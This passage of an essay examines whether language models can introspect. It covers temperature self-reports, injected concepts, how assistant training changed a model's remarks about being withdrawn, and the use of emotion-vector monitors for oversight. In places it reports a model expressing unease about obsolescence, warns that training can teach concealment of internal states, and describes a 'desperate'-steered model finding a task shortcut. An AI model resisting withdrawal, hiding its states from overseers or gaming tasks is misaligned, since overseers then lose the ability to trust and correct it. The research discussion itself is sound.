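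Comșa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini about its temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks each token. At first, Gemini usually denied having one, and sometimes it answered as if the question were about body temperature. They then told Gemini about the setting, asked it to write a sentence about elephants, and asked whether its temperature was high or low. At a low temperature, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth and answered "low". At a high temperature, it wrote about "relentless hordes" stampeding for love and answered "high". These were selected examples, and Comșa and Shanahan did not measure how often Gemini answered correctly.

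They count the correct answers as a minimal kind of introspection because the temperature affected the sentence, the sentence affected the model's reasoning, and the reasoning produced the answer. On this view, the report was accurate because of the state it described. Zakharova replies that anyone could have read the sentence and drawn the same conclusion. A woman who rereads her own muddled paragraph and decides that she must have been anxious when she wrote it is making an inference she could also make about another writer. Zakharova suggests testing whether models judge their own temperature better than they judge another model's.

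She is right about this example if introspection has to draw on more than outward evidence. But her objection is weaker against experiments in which the text contains no clue. When Lindsey injected the concept of capital letters into Claude and it reported something like shouting, someone who read only the conversation could not have known about the injection. Even in such experiments, a model could misidentify whose state it is reporting. With shared emotion vectors, it could represent that someone is desperate and be wrong about whether that someone is itself. Lederman and Mahowald's models often reported an injection in another model as readily as in themselves.

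Zakharova also objects that the term "introspective" covers far too much if it applies to any system that tracks its own states. It would include a network of thermostats that measures every room, adjusts the heating and sends the readings to someone's phone. Comșa and Shanahan can concede much of this objection, because their causal standard serves a different purpose. It requires a model's report to depend on the state it describes, whether or not the model has a self. A homeowner wants thermostat readings to depend on the actual temperature, even if they aren't introspective. Similarly, an overseer wants a model's admission of cheating to depend on whether it cheated.

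According to Zakharova, the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker held that introspection requires a concept of oneself and a concept of the mental state in question. If he is right, a mind that lacks the concept of a state can't introspect on it, but this follows from the meaning of "introspect", so no experiment on people or models could show otherwise. Such a mind might still be able to give a useful description of what it had done.

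### Answers that assistant training shapes

Developers train models on how to talk about themselves, and this can change their answers a great deal. Sofroniew and colleagues asked the versions of Sonnet 4.5 from before and after assistant training how they felt about the possibility of Anthropic withdrawing the model, as it had withdrawn earlier ones. The earlier version said it had no strong fear of being shut down. The later version said that, if it had something like continuous experience, there was "something unsettling about obsolescence". Both versions had learned about shutdown and fear from the same pretraining text, so a missing concept can't explain the difference.

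People also learn what to say about their feelings. Levy realised that villagers might hide things from him, and a boy who grows up hearing that men don't cry may learn to say he is fine. But no family can reward and correct a child's answers as thoroughly as a developer can reward and correct a model's. When a model doesn't report a feeling, it is therefore riskier to infer that it lacks the concept than it would be with a person.

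Besides changing how the model talks, assistant training may also have changed its internal state, so the new answer may match a new state. On the question about withdrawal, activity along the "brooding" vector rose sharply after training, while activity along "cheerful" and "self-confident" fell. But Sofroniew and colleagues measured this activity just before the reply, where it partly reflects the tone of the answer to come, so the match doesn't show that the model was describing its state.

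Anthropic warns that training a model not to express emotion may leave the underlying activity in place and teach the model to conceal it. A developer who penalised every mention of panic might produce a model that has both the state and the concept but mentions neither. Its reports would resemble those of a model that had never learned the concept.

### Activity that outsiders can read and alter

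Levy could not look inside the bereaved man to check whether he was sad. Developers can record everything that happens in their models, so a poor self-report matters less. Anthropic suggests monitoring emotion vectors while a model is in use, so that a spike in the vectors for desperation or panic prompts a closer look at its output. Such a monitor would not depend on the model's self-reports.

Monitoring the "desperate" vector would raise many false alarms, though. The vector is active when the model reads about someone else's crisis. It also became active when Claude noticed during a long programming session that it had used 501,000 tokens, and the model's only response was a plan to be efficient. A developer would have to find out how often high activity leads to misbehaviour before relying on the vector.

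Access to a model's activity also has a drawback with no close parallel in people, because anyone who can alter the activity can alter the reports. Lindsey, for example, made Claude claim that it had meant to write "bread". A report that follows a model's internal state is only as trustworthy as that state, so an overseer would need to know that nobody had tampered with the state.

### States without human names

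A monitor of this kind can find only what its designers thought to look for. Sofroniew and colleagues began with 171 English words and obtained a vector for each. Their method would work for any word they could write stories about, including, as they point out, hunger or soreness, but it can't reveal a state for which English has no word. Fiske's criticism of emotion research applies here, because a list of everyday words may divide up a model's activity in the wrong places.

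In The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about ‘emotions’?*, Nicole Rust raises a related problem with the word "emotion". She compares it to "memory", which can mean the experience of remembering or a laptop's capacity to store and retrieve a file. Anthropic uses "emotion" in the second, functional sense, which need not involve any feeling. She thinks that another word would probably be better but that good alternatives are hard to find.

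Individual labels may also fit badly. Desperate people often panic and plan poorly, but on the list task, the model that Sofroniew and colleagues steered towards "desperate" reasoned in an orderly way and found a shortcut that worked. "Persistence when the honest options have run out" might describe its state better. But the same vector also makes the model more likely to write words such as "urgent" and "bankrupt", and it responds to people who are desperate in the ordinary sense. So "desperate" may be the nearest human word for a state that also has other effects in a model.

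If models have states that differ this much from human ones, hypocognition is a worry even when nothing is filtered from the training data. A model trained on everything people have ever written would still have no word for a state that no person has been in. If asked about such a state, the model would probably choose the nearest human label, much as Americans called the feeling of fingernails on a blackboard "disgust". Its overseers would lack the word too, so they would be less likely to notice that the label was wrong. Restoring accounts of AI misbehaviour that a filter had removed would not help unless one of them happened to describe the state.

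Geiping's models did learn to report facts about their routing that no text describes. For an unnamed tendency, though, researchers would first have to find the state through its effects, perhaps by searching for any activity that regularly comes before cheating, whatever it resembles. They could then train the model to use a new word for the state and test whether its use of the word matches the state in situations new to the model.
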